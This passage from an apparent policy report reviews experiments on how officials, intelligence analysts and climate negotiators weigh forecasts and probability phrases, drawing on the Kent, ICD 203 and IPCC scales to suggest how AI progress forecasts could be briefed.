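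Teichman and Zamir's preferred example is Britain's Climate Change Committee, a permanent body of experts that advises on a carbon budget for each five-year period but leaves the final decision to elected politicians. A standing body could maintain better data and agree in advance on what should trigger action, and both would have been useful in February 2020. It would have made less difference in the autumn, when ministers had the warnings and chose weak restrictions. Teichman and Zamir would leave the choice of restrictions to politicians because it involves people's freedom and income as well as the number of infections.

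## Experiments in which officials were the subjects

Nearly everyone in the experiments on exponential growth was a student or a member of the public. Officials might handle forecasts better because they have experience, expert staff and careers that depend on good judgment, or worse because many have positions to defend and are used to having the last word. Over the past decade or so, researchers have tested military officers, diplomats, civil servants and elected politicians. These experiments covered war, climate, foreign aid and public services rather than AI, so the results concern how officials treat evidence and uncertainty in general.

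### Confidence before the briefing

Officials who are already sure of an answer have little reason to use a forecast, and officials tend to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed 63,130 probability judgments that 1,894 national security officials made in surveys between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and about three quarters were serving military officers. When they gave statements a 90 percent chance of being true, only 58 percent of those statements were true. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain. Online workers who took identical surveys were about equally overconfident.

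The officials were especially prone to false positives, too readily accepting statements that turned out to be false. Friedman thinks this tendency may also lead officials to inflate threats and overrate the chance that the status quo will change. If so, they should intuitively overestimate the chance of rapid AI progress. But the effect may depend on how the question is worded, since an official asked "Will AI progress stall by 2028?" could also be too ready to say yes. Friedman wants intelligence analysts always to consider more than one hypothesis, and people briefing officials on AI could likewise ask about stalled and rapid progress together.

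Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. This result is encouraging for the short training module the Covid inquiry proposed, although overconfidence and exponential growth bias are different errors. The surveys measured quick intuitions, and officials may do better when they have time and can consult colleagues. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts had been too cautious.

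Officials can also be more certain than researchers about programs they know less well. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly program officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of programs such as cash payments to families. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and spread their probabilities over a narrower range, though they said they were less familiar with the programs.

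### How far evidence moves them

A simple formula describes how much weight a person gives to new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

k is the fraction of the gap between their own estimate and the new evidence that a person closes, from 0 (ignoring the evidence) to 1 (adopting it). If an official expects AI to reach some capability in 2036 and a forecaster says 2030, a k of 0.5 moves the official's estimate to 2033.

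Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the right k depends on how uncertain both sides are:

k = V(old) / (V(old) + V(evidence))

V is the variance, a measure of spread. People should change their estimate a lot if they had only a vague idea and the evidence is precise, and very little if they had good reason to be sure and the study is noisy. Overconfident officials understate V(old), so they can follow the rule correctly and still give a forecast too little weight.

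Vivalt and Coville measured k by asking participants for estimates before and after showing them invented study results. They varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and how wide the margins of error were. Participants gave good news more weight than bad news. The difference in k was 0.17 in one analysis, but only 0.08, which could be chance, when the researchers counted only people whose k lay between 0 and 1. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the margins of error, though that result was weaker.

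These biases add up over several studies. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after seeing six typical studies, a typical participant would think a program 9 percent more effective than a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. The participant's range of likely effects would also be 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers, researchers and online workers didn't differ significantly in either bias, but with only about 80 policymakers, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

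A forecast of rapid AI progress may be good news for a minister for industry and bad news for a minister who would have to pay for retraining. If officials favor good news, the ministry that has to prepare the most may give the forecast the least weight.

Climate negotiators were harder to influence. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people at the 2015 Paris conference. About half were negotiators, and eight were heads of delegations. Participants estimated the probabilities that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept their pledges. (Only 18 percent gave four probabilities that added up to 100 percent, so the researchers rescaled the rest.) Participants then saw projections from 30 climate models for a specific emissions path and gave probabilities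 for that path.

Most participants moved towards the models' forecast, and 19 percent adopted it almost exactly, but 18 percent didn't move at all. On average, participants' second answers stayed closer to their first answers than to the models' forecast. Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers. Business students who had prepared for a mock climate negotiation started from similar beliefs and moved further than either group.

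Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information should adopt the forecast. That may be too strict, since models can share the same mistakes and their spread isn't automatically a probability distribution. But the students had the same reason for doubt and still moved further toward the forecast than the policymakers did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the policymakers were more confident in their first answers and that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their countries' positions. Some experts may also have doubted the assumed emissions path and answered a different question from the one asked. An official who gets a conditional forecast about AI could easily do the same and reject the condition instead of reasoning from it.

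### Showing every model

The Paris participants each saw one of three charts. All three had a box covering the middle 90 percent of the models' projections, with a line at the mean. One version added dots for the models outside the box, and another added a dot for each of the 30 models. Policymakers who saw all 30 dots were about 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the models in any given temperature range. Dots for the outliers alone made no difference, and the students responded equally well to all three charts.

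The benefit of the dots is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant when Bosetti and colleagues used other measures, such as the overall distance between a person's answers and the models. However, Vivalt and Coville found a similar benefit in a practice question about temperatures. Participants gave the evidence more weight, by about 0.1 on the k scale, when they saw the range containing the middle half of the values as well as the usual margin of error.

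Both results suggest that officials trust a summary more when they can see some of what it summarizes. A chart of AI timelines could show each forecaster's date as well as the median. A similar chart of Covid doubling times would have helped British ministers in 2020, who saw only SAGE's consensus.

### Insensitivity to size

An official who accepts a forecast still has to decide how much the outcome matters. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested how well 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, most of them in senior positions, did this. The participants read descriptions of six hypothetical programs and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

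Toma and Bell varied how many people a program reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it affected the outcome officials ultimately cared about or only an intermediate step. Some participants saw a version with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest. If officials had valued programs in proportion to their impact, they would have valued one with 100 times the impact 100 times as much.

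The value participants placed on a program rose with its impact to the power of 0.33. This exponent, the *elasticity*, would be 1 if value were proportional to impact. Toma and Bell also tested two decision aids. One showed two versions of the same program side by side, and the other was a calculator that showed the annual cost per person helped at every price. Participants could have worked out the calculator's figures themselves, so it gave them no new facts.

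| Group and aid | Elasticity | Value of a program with 10 times the impact | With 100 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional valuation | 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| Officials, calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

The aids changed neither the programs nor the officials' preferences, so they must have worked by making the numbers easier to understand. Participants who felt less certain of their valuations were also less sensitive to impact. In a related survey, federal employees' most common complaints about using evidence included "uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action." Officials may also have good reasons not to value programs in strict proportion to their impact, since a new program may bring political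 benefits however many people it reaches.

Because of this kind of insensitivity, correcting officials' exponential growth bias may change their priorities surprisingly little. If an official correctly calculates that AI task length will grow 64-fold before a law takes effect, then with an elasticity of 0.33 they would value preparation only about four times as highly as if nothing had changed. This comparison is loose, because nobody knows whether the need for preparation grows in proportion to task length.

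A briefing could easily copy the side-by-side format by showing the same bill under doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months, with everything else held constant. Officials were also more than twice as sensitive to how long a program's effects lasted as to how many people it reached. Toma and Bell suggest that days, months and years are easier to grasp than large counts. The Swiss students also did better with days than with case counts.

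### Words and numbers

Briefers often have to choose between a probability phrase such as "likely" and a percentage. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested a common worry that percentages make guesswork look scientific and push decision makers into rash action. They gave 208 officials at the National War College descriptions of a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Half saw the probabilities as phrases and half as percentages. Another 199 officials at Air University judged only the hostage rescue.

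In the version of the rescue scenario that both groups saw, analysts thought it "likely" (65 percent) that the hostages were in a compound in Syria. If they were, special forces were "very likely" (80 percent) to bring them back alive. Air University officials' support for the rescue averaged 5.33 out of 7 when they read phrases and 4.52 when they read percentages. Their support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with phrases and 4.11 with percentages.

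Among the War College officials, percentages lowered support for the same version of the rescue by 0.92 points. But across all three missions, the average drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that percentages don't make officials reckless, but the evidence that they make officials more cautious comes mainly from the rescue. Percentages made the 1,458 online workers who took part more cautious on all three missions.

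One possible reason is that officials can multiply percentages. If there is a 65 percent chance that the hostages are there, and an 80 percent chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is 52 percent. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much better than that. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether officials were weighing the risks more carefully or disliked acting on numbers. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because participants felt slightly more confident in their decisions when they read percentages.

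Greater caution could push AI policy in either direction. An official who sees a new law as the gamble may want to wait, while one who sees releasing a powerful model as the gamble may want to hold the model back. A briefing that gives the probability of harm should therefore also describe what could happen while officials wait, since doing nothing is easily mistaken for the safe option.

When officials made the estimates themselves, they were less accurate on average if they used percentages. The War College officials answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if not). Officials who used percentages had average errors 14 percent larger than those who used phrases, because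 they chose more extreme values. Their errors were 6 percent larger when the researchers interpreted the phrases as people ordinarily use them. Among the more accurate half of participants, there was no significant difference.

In the later, larger set of surveys, officials showed similar biases whether they used words or numbers. The safest reading is that percentages suit officials who receive forecasts, while officials who produce forecasts first need some practice using percentages.

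### Politicians with something to defend

Elected politicians have often taken a public position before they see the evidence. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. They expected the politicians to reject evidence that contradicted their attitudes, and found that prior attitudes did bias how the politicians interpreted information. The politicians relied more on their prior attitudes when they received more evidence, although the researchers had expected enough evidence to overcome the bias.

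Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan later tried a different remedy, asking people to justify their evaluations. Politicians who had to do this relied even more on their attitudes and less on the information, and they were harder to correct than members of the public. Justifying positions is a large part of a politician's job, so the request may have prompted them to argue their side instead of checking the figures.

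These are the clearest cases of backfire among the experiments on officials. They suggest that adding a second and third chart to a briefing could harden opposition once AI progress has become a party issue. But many officials have no settled view on AI timelines yet, so evidence may still be useful to them, and briefings may do the most good before politicians take sides.

### Officials compared with the public

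In most of these experiments, officials made the same kinds of errors as everyone else. They differed more in how large the errors were and in what corrected them.

| Experiment | Officials | What they did | Compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 1,894 in national security | Judged probabilities | About as overconfident as online workers |
| Friedman and colleagues | 407 in national security | Judged invented missions; some also judged probabilities | More accurate than online workers; similar responses to percentages |
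| Vivalt and Coville | About 80 policymakers among 400 participants | Judged invented studies; many also allocated real money | No significant difference in bias |
| Toma and Bell | 191 US federal employees | Valued invented programs | More sensitive to impact; decision aids helped both groups |
| Bosetti and colleagues | 217 at the Paris conference | Judged future warming | Moved less than students; only officials responded to the chart format |

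The last row shows the risk of testing briefings on convenient substitutes for officials. If Bosetti and colleagues had tested their charts only on the students, they would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

The officials in some of these samples were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues were. Only 13 percent of the federal employees whom Toma and Bell invited completed the survey, and many of Vivalt and Coville's participants were attending workshops on how to evaluate programs. The military colleges, in contrast, had participation rates above 90 percent. Few participants in any of the surveys made final decisions for a whole government, but senior officials often depend on briefings from people like these.

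### Decisions with real consequences

Most participants gave opinions that did not commit them to anything. Vivalt and Coville came closer to a real decision by asking 308 of their participants to divide money among cash payments to families, school meals and further research. The researchers promised to carry out one participant's choice, drawn at random, and did so.

When the reported results for the cash payments were one percentage point better, participants gave the payments about 7 percentage points more of the money. Participants who saw wide margins of error gave the payments about 8 points less and further research about 6 points more. An honest range around an AI timeline may likewise lead officials to commission another study instead of acting. That is reasonable if the study will finish in time, but the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, so a two-year study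 may be out of date when it appears.

The best evidence of an actual change in policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments conducted with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities. In the first, 900 officials from 657 municipalities could pay to learn the results of research on an early childhood program. They were willing to pay about $36 on average, according to a summary by Columbia Business School, so a lack of interest in research was not the main obstacle.

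In the second experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters. This made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The effect is large for a single briefing, though Toma and Bell describe it as arguably modest. The researchers measured what municipalities did rather than what mayors said.

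The reminder letters were an unusually easy policy to adopt because they cost little, brought in money during the mayor's own term and were simple to stop if they didn't work. The mayors also left with the text of a letter they could send. A forecast of AI capability has none of these advantages by itself, but a briefer can add some, for example by attaching a draft clause that brings forward a bill's start date or requires a review after a year.

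## Intelligence estimates and the wording of probability

Intelligence analysts have argued since the 1950s about how to word their forecasts for officials. Most use phrases such as "likely" instead of percentages. Their services publish tables defining each phrase, but readers often understand the phrases differently.

### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA board that had agreed on the phrase, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said his own figure was about 65 percent, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had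 taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the other board members and got answers ranging from 20 to 80 percent, a disagreement they had not noticed when they accepted the wording.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but found that this drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five levels. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts never to strengthen it with words like "serious."

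Many of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart or opposed it, and vague phrases stayed in use. In 1961, military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance," which Kennedy took to mean good odds.

### The current scales

The United States and Britain now have official scales much like Kent's. The American scale comes from ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

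| Kent, 1964 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | |
| | | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
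| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 5% or less |

The United States and Britain share a great deal of intelligence, but an event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has no phrase for exactly 50 percent.

Kent noticed that calling a 30 percent chance of an important event "unlikely" makes the event sound more remote than the analyst intends, and both current scales still have this problem. Suppose analysts see a 30 percent chance that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every 3.6 months until a new law takes effect. An official who reads that this is "unlikely" may plan only for slower growth, but would have more reason to prepare for the faster growth as well if the report said "about three chances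 in ten."

### Probability and confidence

A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while an analyst with one unreliable informant may have low confidence in an estimate of 90 percent. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability phrase in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

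British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it. US agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently, which the National Intelligence University attributes to the lack of a definition in ICD 203.

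Stating probability and confidence in separate sentences may not be enough to prevent confusion. Low confidence should widen the range of probabilities a reader considers plausible without moving its middle. But Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that confidence terms moved the middle more than they changed the width, both for the 41 intelligence analysts they tested and for people outside the profession. An official who reads that rapid AI progress is "likely" and then that analysts have "low confidence" may therefore conclude that it is less likely, even though the analysts were only being honest about their evidence.

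### Whether readers follow the definitions

In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 volunteers, more than half of them Australian, read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely," "unlikely," "likely" or "very likely," and the volunteers gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the phrase. A second could click on a link to the official table, and a third could move the mouse over the phrase to see its range. A fourth saw the range in brackets right after the phrase.

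On average, the volunteers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent when they saw only the phrase and by 66 percent when they saw the brackets. This measure was rather harsh on narrow ranges. A volunteer who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent scored only 60 percent, even though that range lies entirely within the official 55 to 80. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the data without this penalty. Agreement was then 51 percent for the phrase alone, 60 percent with either the link or the mouse, and 82 percent with the brackets. Printing the numbers beside the words therefore improves agreement much more than a table in an appendix does. Volunteers misread "unlikely" more than any other phrase.

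Professional training doesn't solve the problem. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, who didn't fully follow the official meanings either. In the same study, showing probability by the darkness or thickness of lines in a diagram worked no better than words.

Another approach is to define probability phrases the way people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way, and readers understood them better than the official ones. The British government says it chose its current terms partly on this basis.

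### How accurate the forecasts are

Most intelligence organizations do not track whether their forecasts come true, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). A Canadian unit is an exception. From 2005 to 2011, its Middle East and Africa analysts gave each forecast in their internal drafts a number from 0 to 10, but left the numbers out of the finished reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what happened.

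The analysts did very well, putting their probabilities on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their main fault was excess caution. They gave probabilities too close to 50 percent, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same underconfidence in a larger set of forecasts.

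Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50 percent:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the analyst's probability and t is the corrected one. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75 percent into 92 percent and 25 percent into 8 percent. A simpler version, which used only the numbers on the unit's own scale, reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

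The Canadian analysts were too cautious in both directions. They understated the chance of events they thought likely and overstated the chance of events they thought unlikely. A similar unit working on AI would make probable breakthroughs sound too doubtful and improbable ones too plausible. But officials shouldn't simply apply the Canadian correction to AI forecasts. Mandel and Barnes warn other organizations to study their own record first, and the Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were also too vague to score as clearly right or wrong. AI forecasters have mainly erred in a different way, by giving low probabilities to advances that then occurred.

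Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious partly because they had to defend each forecast to a manager. The overconfident officials in Friedman's surveys did not have to do this.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, US intelligence suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) draws on published accounts of what President Obama's advisers said. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 percent. A senior CIA official said 60 percent, most people were near 80, and some went as low as 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about even. After the raid that killed bin Laden, he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview, which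 WUSF (2014) replayed.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. If one urn has 40 red marbles out of 100 and another has 80 out of 100, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 percent chance of getting red. An official who hears 40 percent from one adviser and 80 percent from another, and finds both equally credible, should likewise act on 60 percent. If the higher estimate deserves twice the weight, the combined probability is 67 percent.

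Averaging 40, 60, 80 and 95 gives 69 percent, well above Obama's figure. The estimates could be weighted differently. The lowest came from a "Red Team" told to be skeptical, and the CIA team leader, who gave the highest, may have been too attached to the team's own work. Leaving out both gives 70 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama either gave the low estimates too much weight or fell back on fifty-fifty, as people often do when a question seems complicated.

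John Kay rejects this account in *The Point Of Probabilities*. He argues that Obama's "fifty-fifty" was closer to an admission that nobody knew and was not a calculated probability. Bin Laden's presence in the compound can't show which figure was right, since a single outcome is consistent with both. The difference did not change the decision, and would have mattered only if the raid had been worth the risk at 69 percent but not at 50.

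Obama also lacked a clear answer about whether waiting would help. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state how far their estimate might move as new information arrives, which they call its *responsiveness*. In two of their examples, the estimate today is 70 percent. In the first, analysts have a 35 percent chance of confirming within a month that bin Laden is there, a 15 percent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. In the second, they have exhausted their sources and expect their estimate to be between 60 and 80 percent at the end of the month. Waiting is much more attractive in the first example.

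Officials deciding whether to act on AI now or commission another study need to know how much further study would reduce the uncertainty. They can't tell from "low confidence" whether six more months of data would settle the doubling time or leave it as uncertain as before.

The advice to give one number need not conflict with the Paris experiment, where policymakers responded better when they could see all 30 models, because the chart they saw also marked the average. Obama heard the individual estimates without an average.

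Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Suppose one raises their estimate after testing an unreleased AI model and another raises theirs after learning of a large order for computer chips. Someone who knew both facts might reasonably give a higher probability than either adviser.

### Ignored warnings and false alarms

In 1990, US intelligence agencies made another forecast about Yugoslavia, this time a clear one. They expected the country to stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably to break up within two. They were right, but policymakers ignored them. The CIA's *Unheeded Warning of War* concludes that warnings lead to action only if analysts engage with policymakers and understand their priorities. The agencies also judged that the United States and its allies could do little to keep Yugoslavia together, which gave busy officials a reason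 to put the estimate aside.

Analysts in closer contact with ministers may start to write what they know the ministers want to hear. Kent wanted to keep analysis and policy separate, while Robert Gates, a later head of the CIA, thought analysts who kept their distance from policy would become irrelevant.

The evidence on whether false alarms make officials ignore the next warning is mixed and comes mostly from the public's response to weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where more of the earlier warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated before a hurricane. Neither study tested officials, who hear warnings about many subjects and may blame a whole profession for one mistake.

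Some warnings that look like false alarms were correct. If an analyst correctly gives five unrelated events a 20 percent chance each, there is a 33 percent chance that none will happen (0.8^5). An official who remembers only five warnings and no disasters will think the analyst raised false alarms, unless the official also has the percentages written down and can see that the record is unremarkable.

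Percentages don't always protect a forecaster's reputation, however. In the experiments reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), forecasters who had given an event a low probability kept more credibility with numbers than with words if the event happened, but less if it didn't. When they had given it a high probability, the format made no difference. An AI forecaster who says "80 percent by 2027" and is wrong can therefore expect little protection from having used a number.

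### Objections to percentages

The usual objection to percentages is that they look more precise than the evidence behind them. The British government gives this as its reason for using phrases. An experienced analyst writing in The Cipher Brief complains that ICD 203 asks people to make needlessly fine distinctions of five percentage points, and reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had worked on used its framework. But "likely" covers 25 percentage points in ICD 203, so the directive demands less precision than the complaint suggests. Analysts can also write "about 70 percent" or "60 to 80 percent" to avoid false precision. The earlier experiment on national security professionals found no sign that percentages made them reckless.

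Kent called opponents of fixed meanings for probability words "poets" and supporters "mathematicians." The poets thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and that many readers would miss finer distinctions. Kent admitted that they had a point about readers. The analysts in Irwin and Mandel's study were split about equally between words and numbers, although most found numbers more informative.

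Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the worry that analysts will exaggerate if they know someone will average their estimates. They reply that advisers already have this incentive when a president has to do the averaging, and that colleagues are better placed to notice exaggeration. They also doubt that vagueness offers much protection against blame, since even a vague phrase implies a probability.

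Probability phrases work worst for small probabilities. "Remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million, and the right amount to spend on preventing an AI-related catastrophe might depend on which. Phrases can also imply advice the analyst did not mean to give, which is a problem for analysts who are supposed to stay neutral on policy. Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse.

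### Public estimates about AI

In its public threat assessment of March 2025, ODNI judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The judgment concerned China's plans and did not estimate how capable AI would be by then.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, came closer to giving an AI timeline in May 2025. It said AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyberattacks more effective by 2027. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defenses did not improve. It judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance, which is high enough for hospital and power grid operators to prepare for such attacks.

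## The IPCC's likelihood scale and its readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also defines its probability phrases in a table, but unlike an intelligence service, it writes for 195 governments and publishes everything. Psychologists have tested how people in two dozen countries interpret its sentences, and anyone can see how newspapers and campaigners interpreted its dates. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors write long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers.

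### Likelihood, confidence and approval

The IPCC's current rules come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Under these rules, authors keep the probability of an outcome, which the IPCC calls its likelihood, separate from their confidence in the evidence. The table pairs the IPCC's phrases with the nearest ones on the US intelligence scale.

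| IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

The IPCC uses "likely" for any probability of at least 66 percent, while US intelligence analysts use it for 55 to 80 percent. An event with a 60 percent chance is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report. At 85 percent, an analyst would write "very likely" and the IPCC would write "likely." An official who learned the word from intelligence briefings will tend to read the IPCC's "likely" as weaker than the IPCC means it.

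To set a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use judgment rather than a formula to combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high." If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings. They are also supposed to be only as precise as their knowledge allows, so those who know only the direction of a change give that, and those who know more give an order of magnitude, a range or a full probability distribution. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know," which is what John Kay thinks Obama meant by "fifty-fifty."

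Someone briefing officials on AI could follow the same rules. They might say with very high confidence that time horizons are growing, give the doubling time as a range of 3.6 to 7 months, and describe the evidence on when AI could run a company as limited, with low agreement.

One objection is that the IPCC's likelihoods do not all measure the same thing. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate some with Bayesian statistics, which assign probabilities to hypotheses, and others with frequentist statistics, which do not. Dethier interprets "likely" as describing only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. If so, officials should be wary of multiplying two IPCC likelihoods together.

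Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to make sure the wording still matches the underlying chapters. A government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. But delegates can also remove material, as they did in Berlin in 2014 with charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

### How readers interpret the phrases

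In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could open the IPCC's table with a click, and the rest saw a probability range printed next to each likelihood phrase.

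| Phrase | IPCC range | Median estimate, no range in the text | Median estimate, range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text included no range, volunteers gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70 percent. Printing the ranges in the text cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's limits from 53 to 41 percent, while access to the table helped much less.

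Awkward wording may partly explain the results for the negative phrases. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences to get equal numbers of each phrase, so volunteers read, for example, that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

Some volunteers saw ranges only five or ten percentage points wide, narrower than the IPCC's. Their estimates of what the authors meant also narrowed, which suggests that readers pay attention to the width of a range. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the range to the evidence, as in "likely (80–90%)" for one finding and "likely (66–85%)" for a less certain one.

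They later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, with more than 10,000 people according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. One group had the IPCC's table, and the other saw the numerical ranges next to the phrases. Budescu (2016) told the IPCC that in every sample the public read its phrases as closer to 50 percent than intended. *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, from the news outlet FERN, reports that 27 percent of people read the phrases as intended, and 40 percent did when they saw the numbers too. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent. For the most extreme phrases, printing the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings.

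Readers who misjudge "very likely" have little room to err upward, so some pull toward 50 percent is unavoidable. Officials who read this way would still take a strong warning about AI for a moderate one, and would think a remote danger much more likely than the authors do. If they prepare for a 5 percent risk as though it were 33 percent, they will probably remember it as a false alarm.

These readers were members of the public, and the experiment at the Paris climate conference showed that officials can respond to a format differently from the public. Still, printing a range in the text takes almost no space or effort. The IPCC's 2021 summary for policymakers left the ranges in a footnote.

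### Whether consensus reports understate extremes

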